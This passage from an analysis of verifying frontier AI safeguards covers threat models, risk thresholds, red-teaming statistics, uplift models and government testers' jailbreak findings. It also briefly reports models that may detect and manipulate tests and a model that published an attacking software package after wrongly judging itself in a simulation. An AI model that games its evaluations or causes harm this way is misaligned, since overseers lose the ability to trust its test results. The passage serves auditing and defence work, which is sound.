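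- **Excluded:** States, employees who can reach the weights, and requests for single facts found in textbooks. A separate assessment covers theft.

An auditor can now answer several questions that the original phrase left open:

- Who should play the attacker? Small teams with science degrees, who may copy other people's jailbreaks.
- Would one afternoon of testing be enough? No, because the attackers return to the model for months.
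- Does one forbidden answer count as a failure? Not by itself, but a method that keeps producing useful answers does.
- Should the auditor test a partner's website? Yes, and the contractors' accounts as well.
- Does a break-in by a foreign intelligence service count against the safeguards? Not in this assessment.
- Can the developer cite the result after replacing its classifier? No.

The rewritten version still does not say how much risk from these 50 groups would be acceptable, which requires a risk threshold.

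### What the auditor has to bring

A detailed threat model makes the auditor's job harder, because someone has to judge whether an AI model's answers would help at the steps where attackers usually fail, and a specialist in jailbreaks may know nothing about biology. Anthropic drew on experts from SecureBio and the consultancy Deloitte for its threat models. Both also helped to develop its tests, and Deloitte graded a trial of how much Anthropic's AI models helped people plan to acquire a weapon. Using the same experts for these tasks makes sense when expertise is scarce, but an auditor should also consult someone who had no part in writing the threat model, since the people who wrote it are less likely to notice what they left out.

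The attackers in a test should resemble those in the threat model. Under the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic had to show that attackers with "realistic access levels and resources" would be very unlikely to obtain dangerous help consistently. Professional red-teamers can still take part, because real attackers may copy what professionals find. Testers limited to three accounts and two days would not represent a group that has a year and can replace every account the developer closes.

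Auditors also have to cover every route on the list or say which ones they left out. The ASL-3 standard applied to models on partners' systems as well as Anthropic's own, and the partners' safeguards may differ. If an auditor tests the public app but not partner systems, a favourable result applies only to the app.

Finally, the contract should require auditors to report serious threats that they find outside the list. Otherwise, an auditor who discovered a threat from an unlisted group of contractors could decide that reporting it was someone else's responsibility. This requirement goes further than Brundage and colleagues' proposal to let auditors adjust the scope of an audit as problems emerge.

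### Who should write the threat model

Critics reasonably object that a fixed threat model can hide any danger it does not list, and that a developer can choose an attacker it knows it can stop. In May 2026 Anthropic changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons from AI that could "significantly help" attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web, the August Risk Report acknowledged that the company's models might give relevant attackers significant uplift but concluded that they did not meet the new threshold. Anthropic said the change tracked the threat of concern better. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected that the change left out other ways a model could help, and found it odd that the report's main threat models excluded cyber risks.

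The same report illustrates the problem of unlisted dangers. Anthropic argued that the risk from sabotage outside its eight routes was low. The LessWrong post criticised this as unsatisfying, because it amounted to saying that the company had tried hard to think of other routes. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, discusses incidents found during reviews of the company's tests. In one, the model Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be an attack if its environment were real, but wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. An accidental attack on outsiders does not clearly fit any of the eight routes. The earliest of the incidents went undetected for about three months.

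But omitting the list would solve neither problem. A developer that promises only to stop "bad actors" can choose its opponent after seeing the results, and nobody can point to the change. With a written threat model, critics can compare the old and new versions, as Mowshowitz did. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, another post on LessWrong, proposes that Risk Reports include a section on risks not considered, with a reason for each omission. Auditors can also compare the list with past misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber operations, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. That comparison helps only with detected threats, and RAND assumes that capable attackers have methods that security experts do not yet know about.

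The stronger remedy is to take some of the choice away from the developer. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that companies have no agreed way to judge such safeguards or compare them with each other's, and recommends shared benchmarks. In June 2026 Anthropic itself proposed that developers be required to test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of control of AI, and to answer to a government agency.

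A public body is best placed to set the minimum list of attackers and harms, since it can draw on intelligence about real groups and has less reason to choose a weak opponent. A common list would also prevent a developer from gaining an advantage over its competitors by defending against weaker attackers. The developer should fill in the products and access routes, because only the developer knows them all. The auditor should be free to reject exclusions made without good reason and to add threats, since a common list could have the same gap for every company.

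### Secret threat models

Detailed threat models for weapons could help the attackers they describe. In 2025, Anthropic withheld the specifics of its biological threat models to avoid encouraging attempts at misuse. Its February 2026 report was redacted on public safety grounds, including one entire section on safeguards. The public therefore cannot fully see what the company tested or whether it tested the right things.

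Most of the fields, however, are safe to publish. The invented example above states the attackers' skill and budget, their access, the products, the period and the exclusions without giving anyone technical help. The dangerous details are mainly in the route, and even there Anthropic published its assumption that attackers would need the model's help for weeks or months. A developer therefore doesn't need to withhold the whole threat model because one field is sensitive.

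An outsider can read the full version, including the parts that must stay secret, and report on it. Under Anthropic's current policy, external reviewers would see Risk Reports with almost no redactions. They would say publicly whether they agreed with the reasons for the redactions and whether the hidden material affected any of their disagreements with the company. Readers would still have to trust the reviewers but would no longer depend on the developer alone.

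The policy requires such a review only when a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the redactions are significant, or when the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for one. The trust had not asked for one when The Next Web reported on the August report. The company could therefore withhold the sensitive parts of a biological threat model from the public without an outside reviewer having to confirm that they describe a realistic attacker.

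## Why vague and very high risk thresholds are hard to verify

A complete threat model specifies whom the safeguards must stop, but not how often they may fail. To judge that, an auditor needs a risk threshold, which is the level of expected harm, or the probability of harm, above which the risk counts as unacceptable. Developers' thresholds are hard to verify because they are vague and because they are very high, two separate problems that people often conflate.

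If a developer promises only that risk will be "acceptable", an auditor has no standard to compare measurements of the safeguards with, however thorough they are. More precise wording can fix that problem, but a very high threshold is hard to verify even when it is clear. Attacks that kill thousands of people, for example, are so rare that an auditor has little evidence of how likely the next one is. A developer who promises to prevent only attacks of that size can also keep the promise while many smaller attacks succeed.

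Some thresholds are both very high and vague. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. That sets a high and fairly precise bar for harm, but OpenAI commits only to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm and gives no probability.

### One set of results, two verdicts

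The current safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all leave undefined the terms that their risk thresholds depend on. Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI's version 2 dates from April 2025, and the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting it.

The invented threat model has 50 small groups that want to make a biological weapon. Suppose two of 100 test teams matching the description of these groups get sustained help from the AI model, and experts estimate that such help raises a group's chance of carrying out a deadly attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Across the 50 groups, the chance of at least one attack then rises from about 0.50% to 0.59%. Two auditors who accept all these figures could still disagree about whether the risk crosses a vaguely worded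 threshold.

| Wording | Why one auditor passes the safeguards | Why another fails them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: attackers "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" | The chance of an attack rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point | The chance rises by almost a fifth, and a group that gets help becomes ten times as dangerous |
| OpenAI: safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | 98 of 100 teams got nowhere | Identity checks would have reduced the risk further |
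| Google DeepMind: mitigations bring the risk to "an acceptable level" | A rival's public model would help the same groups more readily | An attack could kill 1,000 people, whatever rivals do |

Neither auditor has misread the policy. The companies partly concede the point. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" and says it aims to balance safety with innovation. Anthropic notes that developers may hold very different views of what good risk assessment looks like. The AI Lab Watch post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes the related complaint that OpenAI's framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI does not state how much assurance its safeguards must provide.

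### Scoring the frameworks

The most detailed study of this problem comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates developers' risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

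The results on risk thresholds were especially poor, with every company scoring below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept. Companies used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and phrases such as "may consider" for actions as important as pausing development. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account. This limitation is serious because laws in California and the European Union now refer to the frameworks.

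One criterion is whether third parties verify that deployment measures meet their threshold. Companies commit to little of this in their current frameworks. OpenAI will have outsiders stress-test its safeguards if it decides a deployment warrants this and good testing is available. Anthropic commissions a third-party review roughly once a year, but the reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures and does not judge the outcome.

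The percentages measure how closely a document matches an ideal taken from an earlier SaferAI proposal, so a company that rejects the proposal will score badly however safe its models are. The researchers also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and a company may do more or less than it writes. But they published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can check any they doubt. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both revised their frameworks since.

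### Risks below a high threshold

Precision does not make a threshold much easier to verify when the threshold lies far above anything that has happened. One of Anthropic's most precise thresholds is for automating AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. In Anthropic's example, if computing power and better methods together normally improve AI ninefold in a year, doubling the speed would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold improvement.

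In that example, a jump from ninefold to thirtyfold a year would fall short of the threshold, although progress would be about 55% faster. The company would not have to treat the threshold as crossed, so the policy would not require the outside review tied to it. Anthropic itself suggests that it may be sensible to have earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and carry lighter duties.

A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 (for instance, in four weeks) and sustains that pace for several months. An auditor could verify this from dated records, but only after months of the acceleration that the threshold is supposed to guard against. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which would appear early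 enough to act on but is vaguely defined.

Google DeepMind considers a model's risk acceptable if the model reaches none of its thresholds, so its process does not examine dangers below them. In April 2026 it added a lower tier for significant but not severe harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and another for models that might undermine human control, but none for cyberattacks. Lower tiers leave less risk unexamined, and they are easier to test because smaller harms are more common.

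### What a clean test result can prove

Even with a clear threshold, auditors may need more tests than they can run. Suppose a safeguard fails each independent trial with probability *p*. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If no failures occur, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, since any higher rate would make that result less likely. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small *p* the bound is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

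| Claim about the failure rate | Clean trials needed | Working time at one hour per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 30 | Under a week |
| Below 1% | 300 | About two months |
| Below 0.1% | 3,000 | A year and a half |
| Below one in a million | 3 million | 1,500 years |

One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the auditor would need some 475 trials to support "below 1%" instead of 300.

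The 50 groups in the threat model each have a year, so a realistic trial is a whole campaign by a team. A single prompt is usually the wrong unit, even though software can send millions of them to a model. Suppose an auditor runs 50 campaigns and all of them fail. The upper bound on one group's chance of success is then about 6%. If the true rate were that high, the chance that at least one of the 50 real groups would succeed would be about 95%. To support the claim that this chance is below 5%, the auditor would need about 3,000 campaigns without a single success.

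The same arithmetic applies to the bug bounty on Claude Fable 5, which produced no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours. If each hour counts as an independent trial, the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.3% an hour. At that rate, someone who worked for 300 hours would have a 59% chance of success. The true rate may be far lower, but 1,000 hours of testing are too few to establish that.

### Attackers are not random draws

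The rule of three also assumes that the trials and future attacks are drawn at random from the same pool. Factory inspectors can come close to this by picking items off the production line at random, but attackers search for inputs that get past the safeguard. If one prompt in a billion gets past a classifier, a random sample of a million prompts will almost certainly miss it, yet a skilled attacker who studies how the classifier responds may find it in a week.

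Attackers also share what they find. Once someone publishes a working jailbreak, the safeguard's failure rate against everyone who copies it may be close to 100% until the developer blocks it. The 50 groups' attempts are then no longer independent, because they can all use the same jailbreak. Developers adapt too, so a safeguard may do better in practice than in the test if the developer retrains its classifier.

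When the threat is the model itself, the model may detect tests and behave differently in them than in real use. Anthropic declines to guarantee that it will keep sabotage risk low, partly because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

The bound is therefore best read as a minimum requirement. An auditor with only 30 trials cannot support a claim of 99% reliability, even under the most favorable assumptions. After 300 trials without a failure the claim is possible, but how much the auditor can learn from them about real attackers depends on who the testers were and how hard they tried.

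### Proxies and models of the risk

Auditors cannot run a trial of the catastrophe itself, so they have to estimate its probability from other quantities: how many groups will try, how many will get past the safeguards, how much the model's help improves their chances, and how many people an attack would kill. Red-teaming provides evidence about how many groups will get past the safeguards, but estimates of the other quantities come mainly from intelligence, history and expert judgement.

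The uncertainties multiply, so if experts' estimates of three of these quantities each span a factor of ten, the final answer spans a factor of 1,000, and a precise limit may lie anywhere inside that range. An auditor can verify that the developer multiplied correctly and reported its tests honestly, but will find it much harder to establish whether the experts' estimates were good.

Developers often use proxies for the model's abilities, such as GPT-6 Astra's score on virology questions, which OpenAI compared with a warning mark. The score is easy to verify, but it doesn't establish whether the model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI treats such marks as indications, and its Safety Advisory Group makes the decision by "holistic judgment". This is reasonable, because someone who can answer questions about laboratory work may still fail at doing it.

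### Thresholds that depend on competitors

Some developers measure their risk against what other companies have released. The GovAI brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports explicit or implicit versions of this approach in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The reasoning is that if a rival already offers an equally capable model with weak safeguards, attackers will use that one, so strict safeguards elsewhere will add little protection.

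Verifying such a claim requires establishing that the rival's model has crossed the threshold, that its safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues point out that companies struggle to do this even for their own models. Anthropic was unsure whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold when it applied stronger safeguards. Rivals may also keep their safeguards confidential. A company's likely errors are overrating a rival's model and overlooking some of its protections, and both make relaxation look more justified. An auditor is in an even worse position, because a contract with one company gives no access to another's systems.

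The total risk may also rise when a second company relaxes its safeguards, because more people then have access to a poorly guarded model and an attacker can combine two models with different strengths. Small increases also add up. If each new release is 5% riskier than the one before, the risk is 63% higher after ten releases, even though each step looks minor. The brief compares a company that relaxes its safeguards because a competitor has done so to an airline asking its regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport rules do use a relative standard, but it requires a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones.

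OpenAI's version requires the company to rigorously confirm what the rival has done, conclude that the overall risk would not meaningfully increase, announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Outsiders would at least learn from the announcement that there was something to check. OpenAI also uses two baselines. It compares a model with a fixed baseline, the tools of 2021, to judge whether the model has reached the High biological threshold, but it takes other companies' current models into account when deciding whether the safeguards are sufficient.

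Anthropic has since made its commitment to pause depend on its competitors. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. It now promises to delay a model that crosses its automation threshold only if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors can make strong arguments that their own models are safe and Anthropic has yet to match them. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in, so an auditor could rarely prove that it had broken the promise. An auditor can verify one check that the policy adds, which is that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report if a comparison with rivals plays a major role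 in a decision to proceed.

### Thresholds that move as models approach

A developer can also revise a threshold when a model comes close to it. Anthropic did so when it excluded more insiders in May 2025 and when it changed its wording on biological weapons a year later. Its online record of policy changes includes an earlier example (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished some tests three days after its three-month deadline and had not designed the tests in one field to establish the required safety margin, a sixfold buffer for further scaling. The new version of the policy extended the deadline to six months and dropped the fixed margin.

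Anthropic said it made both changes because frequent deadlines had left its staff less time to improve the tests and nobody could predict a sixfold margin with confidence. These are good reasons, but the late tests would have met the new deadline, and an auditor could no longer fault the company for missing a sixfold margin.

OpenAI also changed its rules in April 2025, when it dropped its commitment not to release a model that presented more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI said it removed the "low" and "medium" levels because they had played no practical part in its work.

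The same version required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model with Critical cyber capability until the company had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached it. Eleven days later, the company was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

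Whether OpenAI halted development as required depends on how one reads the rule, and OpenAI was free to write the Critical standard that would end its obligation to halt. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Many Astra workloads stayed paused, but some training continued under stricter security. One auditor could conclude that OpenAI followed the rule by specifying new controls and stopping whatever failed to meet them. Another could object that all of the work should have stopped because the framework still had no Critical standard.

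Revision does not always mean weakening. OpenAI's new measures were expensive, and monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. Stelling and colleagues argue only that outsiders cannot tell adaptation from weakening unless companies log and justify each change. Anthropic's log, which includes the company's own lapses, is useful for that reason.

### The case for flexible wording

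Developers can reasonably defend vague thresholds on the grounds that the science is young and a precise rule written too early can be wrong. Anthropic's automation threshold is an example. Readers could take the February 2026 version to mean either that AI progress had doubled in speed or that researchers had become twice as productive, so the company clarified it in April. By July it had noticed that the threshold didn't address a case where AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would not count and revised the threshold again, remarking that it had "proven difficult to operationalize".

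Fixed tests also go out of date, so a developer bound to an old one might pass it while missing a new danger. Numerical estimates can also create false confidence. If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1,000, a company that reports a risk of 0.03% has told its readers little, and it may have chosen convenient inputs to reach that figure. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities emerge at each level and make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

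These arguments justify flexibility about how to measure a risk, but they are a much weaker reason for not defining how much risk is acceptable. Deciding how many deaths a company may risk causing, and at what probability, is a question of values and doesn't require better tests. A company already makes this judgment implicitly each time it releases a model, and stating a limit would at least let others object to it.

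When a threshold is worded flexibly, outsiders also have to trust the developer more as the evidence becomes harder to interpret. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had reached its then-current research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". METR found the company's published argument on automated research inadequate. Because there was no agreed limit, Anthropic and its critics had to argue about both the evidence and how much of it was enough.

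### Proposed repairs

Stelling and colleagues recommend a chain of thresholds, based on practice in other high-risk industries. The chain starts with a risk tolerance, which is a limit on the probability and severity of harm, followed by pairs of measurable proxies. In each pair, a key risk indicator tracks how dangerous the model is, for instance by its score on a biology test, and a key control indicator tracks how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator passes a set level, the control indicator must also reach a set level, and if it cannot, the company pauses. The company must also use a model of the risk to explain why meeting the control level keeps the remaining risk below the limit, and leave a margin for error.

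Parts of this already exist. OpenAI plans to identify a measure and an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard. Anthropic promises that its classifiers will be at least as robust as its first ones, and aims for its own red team to be better at finding jailbreaks than its bug bounty participants are. OpenAI also aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its new monitoring system surfaces something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An auditor could use timestamps to verify that OpenAI met these time limits, but not to determine how much dangerous activity the monitor misses.

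Suppose a regulator allows the model to add at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. The experts estimate that sustained help adds 9 in 10,000 to a group's chance of success. If a fraction *q* of the 50 groups gets help, the added risk is about 50 × *q* × 0.0009, which stays within the limit as long as *q* is below about 2.2%. The safeguards would then have to keep *q* below that threshold, and by the rule of three, about 135 campaigns in which testers never get sustained help would support the claim that they do.

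A numeric limit gives the two auditors who disagreed about "significantly" something to check. Two successes in 100 campaigns is a rate of 2%, just inside the limit, but the 95% upper bound on that rate is about 6%, well above it. The rule therefore has to state whether the limit applies to the observed rate or the upper bound. It also has to cover the whole industry, because ten companies that each used their full allowance could together add a risk of 1 in 100. Anthropic thinks third parties should ultimately decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate, and a body with that power could divide a shared limit among developers.

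The weakest part of the calculation is the estimate of how much the model's help raises a group's chance of success. If the experts decide that a group with sustained help has a 1 in 500 chance instead of 1 in 1,000, the permitted failure rate falls to about 1% and the auditor needs about 285 clean campaigns. Red-teaming cannot show which estimate is right.

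## Testing safeguards against the specified attacker

Red-teaming can measure fairly directly how much work it takes to get past the safeguards, which is one quantity in the risk calculation. To apply that figure to the attackers in the threat model, an auditor has to know who did the red-teaming, on which system and under what rules.

### The five steps of an evaluation

In February 2025 the AI Security Institute proposed a process that starts from the threat model and continues after release. The five steps below are in the institute's own wording, and are applied to the hypothetical case of 50 small groups that want a biological weapon.

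1. *State Safeguard Requirements.* The developer writes down what the safeguards must prevent and who will try to defeat them. Here, they must deny the 50 groups sustained help.
2. *Establish a Safeguards Plan.* The developer lists its measures. System safeguards, such as classifiers, withhold dangerous help from people who can use the model. Access safeguards, such as identity checks, keep attackers away from the model altogether. Maintenance safeguards, such as a procedure for repairing a classifier after a new jailbreak, keep the other measures working.
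3. *Document Evidence of Sufficiency.* The developer collects results from red-teaming, from fixed sets of prompts and from automated attacks. The institute considers third parties important at this step, either to gather evidence or to assess what the developer gathered.
4. *Establish a Plan for Regular Assessment.* People keep finding new jailbreaks after release, so the developer plans further tests.
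5. *Decide Whether the Evidence and Assessment Plan are Sufficient.* The developer combines the evidence and the plan into a written argument that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on meeting them. The institute sees value in letting outsiders criticise this argument and in publishing a redacted version.

The developer makes the final decision, and outsiders can inform or criticise it but cannot veto it. The steps also don't set a risk threshold, so the developer still has to decide how much resistance is enough.

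### What makes red-teaming informative

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a test for a hypothetical developer in enough detail to run it. Specialists in the threat write dangerous requests that represent the help an attacker would need. Red-teamers try to get the guarded model to fulfil them, and the developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. Each tester's results form a curve relating hours spent evading the safeguards to requests fulfilled. An auditor can compare this curve with the time a real attacker might be willing to spend, which a verdict of "broken" or "not broken" would not allow.

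The attacker in this example is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The testers should, on average, be more competent than this novice and have at least the same resources. They may also search the internet for jailbreaks or buy them, as a novice could. If such testers need 60 hours to bypass the safeguards, most novices working alone will probably need longer. This inference fails for attackers more skilled than the testers.

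Developers often show testers information that customers cannot see. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government red-teamers direct access to its classifiers' scores, which helped them refine their attacks. OpenAI told outside testers of GPT-6 Astra at which stage its safeguards had blocked them. If testers fail despite this help, that is stronger evidence that the safeguards work than if they had failed after the same number of hours without it. An ordinary customer might also need much longer to succeed than testers who had this help. A report of how many hours testers spent should therefore also state what access they had.

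To encourage testers to try hard, Clymer and colleagues would pay them large sums for succeeding in the way the threat model describes, and would exclude anyone with a conflicting interest, such as shares in the company. Someone who finds a jailbreak might still prefer to sell it, so their hypothetical developer buys jailbreaks on the black market if the price falls to what a novice might pay. The developer also avoids training its safeguards on the testers' attempts, except through its routine repairs, because the safeguards could otherwise become good at stopping these testers without becoming much better at stopping anyone else.

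Testers can fail because the model cannot do the task, whatever its safeguards. When Anthropic tested the cyber safeguards of Claude Fable 5, it chose tasks that weaker models, at the level of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, could usually complete. So if a tester could not get Fable to finish one, the safeguards were the likely cause. The opposite mistake is to count a jailbreak as a success when it leaves the model too impaired to be useful. OpenAI checks for this by measuring how well the jailbroken model performs on ExploitBench, a benchmark for writing attacks on software.

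#### The whole system or one part

According to the Frontier Model Forum, testing each safeguard separately helps a developer locate weaknesses, and testing them together can reveal failures that arise even when each one works properly. GovAI says that most evaluations today concentrate on safeguards in the model and do not fully cover those around it, such as access controls and monitoring after release. For example, OpenAI's main jailbreak scores for Astra come from the model without its production classifiers, so they measure how well the refusal training works but not the other barriers a customer would face.

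Some safeguards are awkward to test together. If red-teamers keep having their accounts banned by the developer, they spend their time opening new ones and learn little about the classifiers. Clymer and colleagues solve this by running two tests. In the main test, the developer tells the testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. In the other, a separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account. If each new account takes four hours, a tester with ten bans has 40 hours added to the total. Experts have to adjust the figure because real attackers may also use illegal methods that testers cannot.

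A result for one kind of request may not hold for another. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of UK AISI's red team said one model took the team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests, and attributed the gap to developers' investment in defences against a narrow set of dangers. Results can also differ between products, so GovAI recommends that developers report how adequate their safeguards are for each major way they offer a model.

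When the threat is the model itself, testers also have to choose how it will misbehave. A poor choice can make a monitor seem more reliable than it is. UK AISI examined this problem in a November 2026 case study.

#### Timing the repairs

Red-teaming before release tests the safeguards at one point in time. After release, many more people attack them, and any of them may publish a jailbreak. How quickly the developer notices and repairs a failure therefore matters as much as how long the first jailbreak took to find. The hypothetical developer keeps its red team working after release, retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks, and promises to reduce the risk within a month if it is heading above the limit. If the developer cannot repair the safeguards in time, it restricts access to the model.

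An auditor can time this process from the report of a flaw to a successful retest. The retest should include variations on the original attack, since a repair may block only the exact version the testers submitted. OpenAI tested Astra this way, using both old jailbreaks and systematic variations on them.

### From hours of effort to an estimate of risk

UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025), which introduces the paper by Clymer and colleagues, asks what developers should measure and what result would be good enough for a given level of risk. The paper's answer is an "uplift model", a calculation that converts the testers' hours into expected harm. The expected harm in a year is

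*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts, *D* is the damage from a successful one, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who works for time *t*. The function *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to work, so the integral is their average chance of success. The developer calculates *R* for a world with the guarded model and a world without it, and the difference is the uplift.

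Safeguards reduce *R* by making attackers spend longer to reach the same chance of success. Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and can use five a day, so that an unguarded model would provide them in 20 days. If the red team's results suggest that evading the safeguards for all 100 would take another 30 days, the attacker needs 50 days to reach the same point. Attackers who give up before then have a lower chance of success. In symbols, if *Q* is the number of requests a day and *E*(*r*) is the time needed to evade the safeguards for *r* requests, then

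*p*(guarded, *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*(unguarded, *r*/*Q*)

#### An invented example

A simpler calculation shows how much the result depends on each input. Suppose that 1,000 people a year would try to misuse a model and that its help would add 0.1 percentage points to each person's chance of success. Without safeguards, the model would cause 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 added success a year. Suppose also that red-teamers find that getting past the safeguards takes 60 hours, and experts estimate that 2% of the 1,000 people would persist that long. The other 98% would give up and get no help from the model.

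| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Effort needed to evade the safeguards | 60 hours | Measured by red-teamers |
| Would-be misusers a year | 1,000 | Judgement |
| Share who persist through that effort | 2% | Judgement |
| Added chance of success for each who persists | 0.1% | Judgement, informed by tests of the model's abilities |

The added successes fall to 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years on average. If the limit is 0.05 a year, the safeguards pass. But if 20% of people would persist instead of 2%, the figure is 0.2 a year, four times the limit, even though the red team's result is still 60 hours.

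The 60 hours affect the result only through the experts' opinion of how many people would keep trying for that long. The developer could improve this estimate by checking how long blocked users keep trying, although it may fail to recognise the most determined attackers. The other judgements matter just as much, because doubling the number of misusers or the added chance of success doubles the result.

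The calculation at least narrows the dispute. If the two sides accept the other inputs, the safeguards pass when fewer than 5% of people would persist and fail when more would, so the two sides should argue about that percentage rather than whether 60 hours is "sufficient".

The example also assumes that every attacker has to do the 60 hours of work. If someone publishes a jailbreak that anyone can use, all 1,000 people can get help, and the rate of added successes returns to one a year. At that rate, about 11 days of exposure would use up the rest of the year's limit.

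The 11-day figure is based on the assumption that harm follows at once. Clymer and colleagues considered attacks that take much longer, and simulated a sudden failure of all the safeguards. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, because attackers still had to carry out their projects. A developer that repaired the safeguards or restricted access within a month would therefore act in time. Clymer and colleagues chose one month arbitrarily, and acknowledge that it would be far too long if a jailbreak let someone cause a catastrophe within days.

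#### What the example safety case leaves to judgement

Clymer and colleagues build these pieces into a safety case, whose main claim is that the model adds no more than a stated amount of risk. To support this, the developer argues that only one route to harm matters, that the tests overstate the attackers' success, and that it will respond to new failures in time. Much of the evidence is expert judgment about whether the requests represent what attackers would ask and whether the inputs to the uplift model are cautious enough.

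Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the risk model's assumptions are false. For instance, it assumes a fixed number of attempts a year, although a more helpful AI model might encourage more people to try. They call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think an uncertain model is generally better than none. A developer can choose pessimistic inputs, but if every input is pessimistic, the model will raise false alarms. The method is therefore better for finding the judgements a decision depends on than for producing a risk figure an auditor could certify.

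### What outside testers found

#### Biological misuse

The strongest evidence that safeguards have improved comes from UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The institute's experts needed about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the later of two models released six months apart. According to the UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time rose from minutes to several hours. But the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

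These results support the claim that the better safeguards would delay a novice working alone, but they do not show that the safeguards would hold out against the 50 groups for a year. Experts needed several hours, and nobody has measured how much longer a biology graduate would take. The improvement does not extend to every model. In Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute attributes most of the variation in robustness to how much effort and money companies put into their defences. It had seen less progress with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

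UK AISI's biological red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks, and the institute says it helped fix critical ones. Weekly testing of OpenAI's products began in May 2025, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of the company's own account. Repeated testing resembles a patient attacker's efforts more closely than a single test before release does, but fixing many vulnerabilities doesn't show how many remain.

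The same summary includes one of the few published repair times. In 2025 CAISI, the American institute, found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and demonstrated an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This is good evidence that the company can act quickly on a well-documented report from a government partner, but little evidence about biological misuse or about flaws that the finder keeps secret.

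#### Cyberattacks

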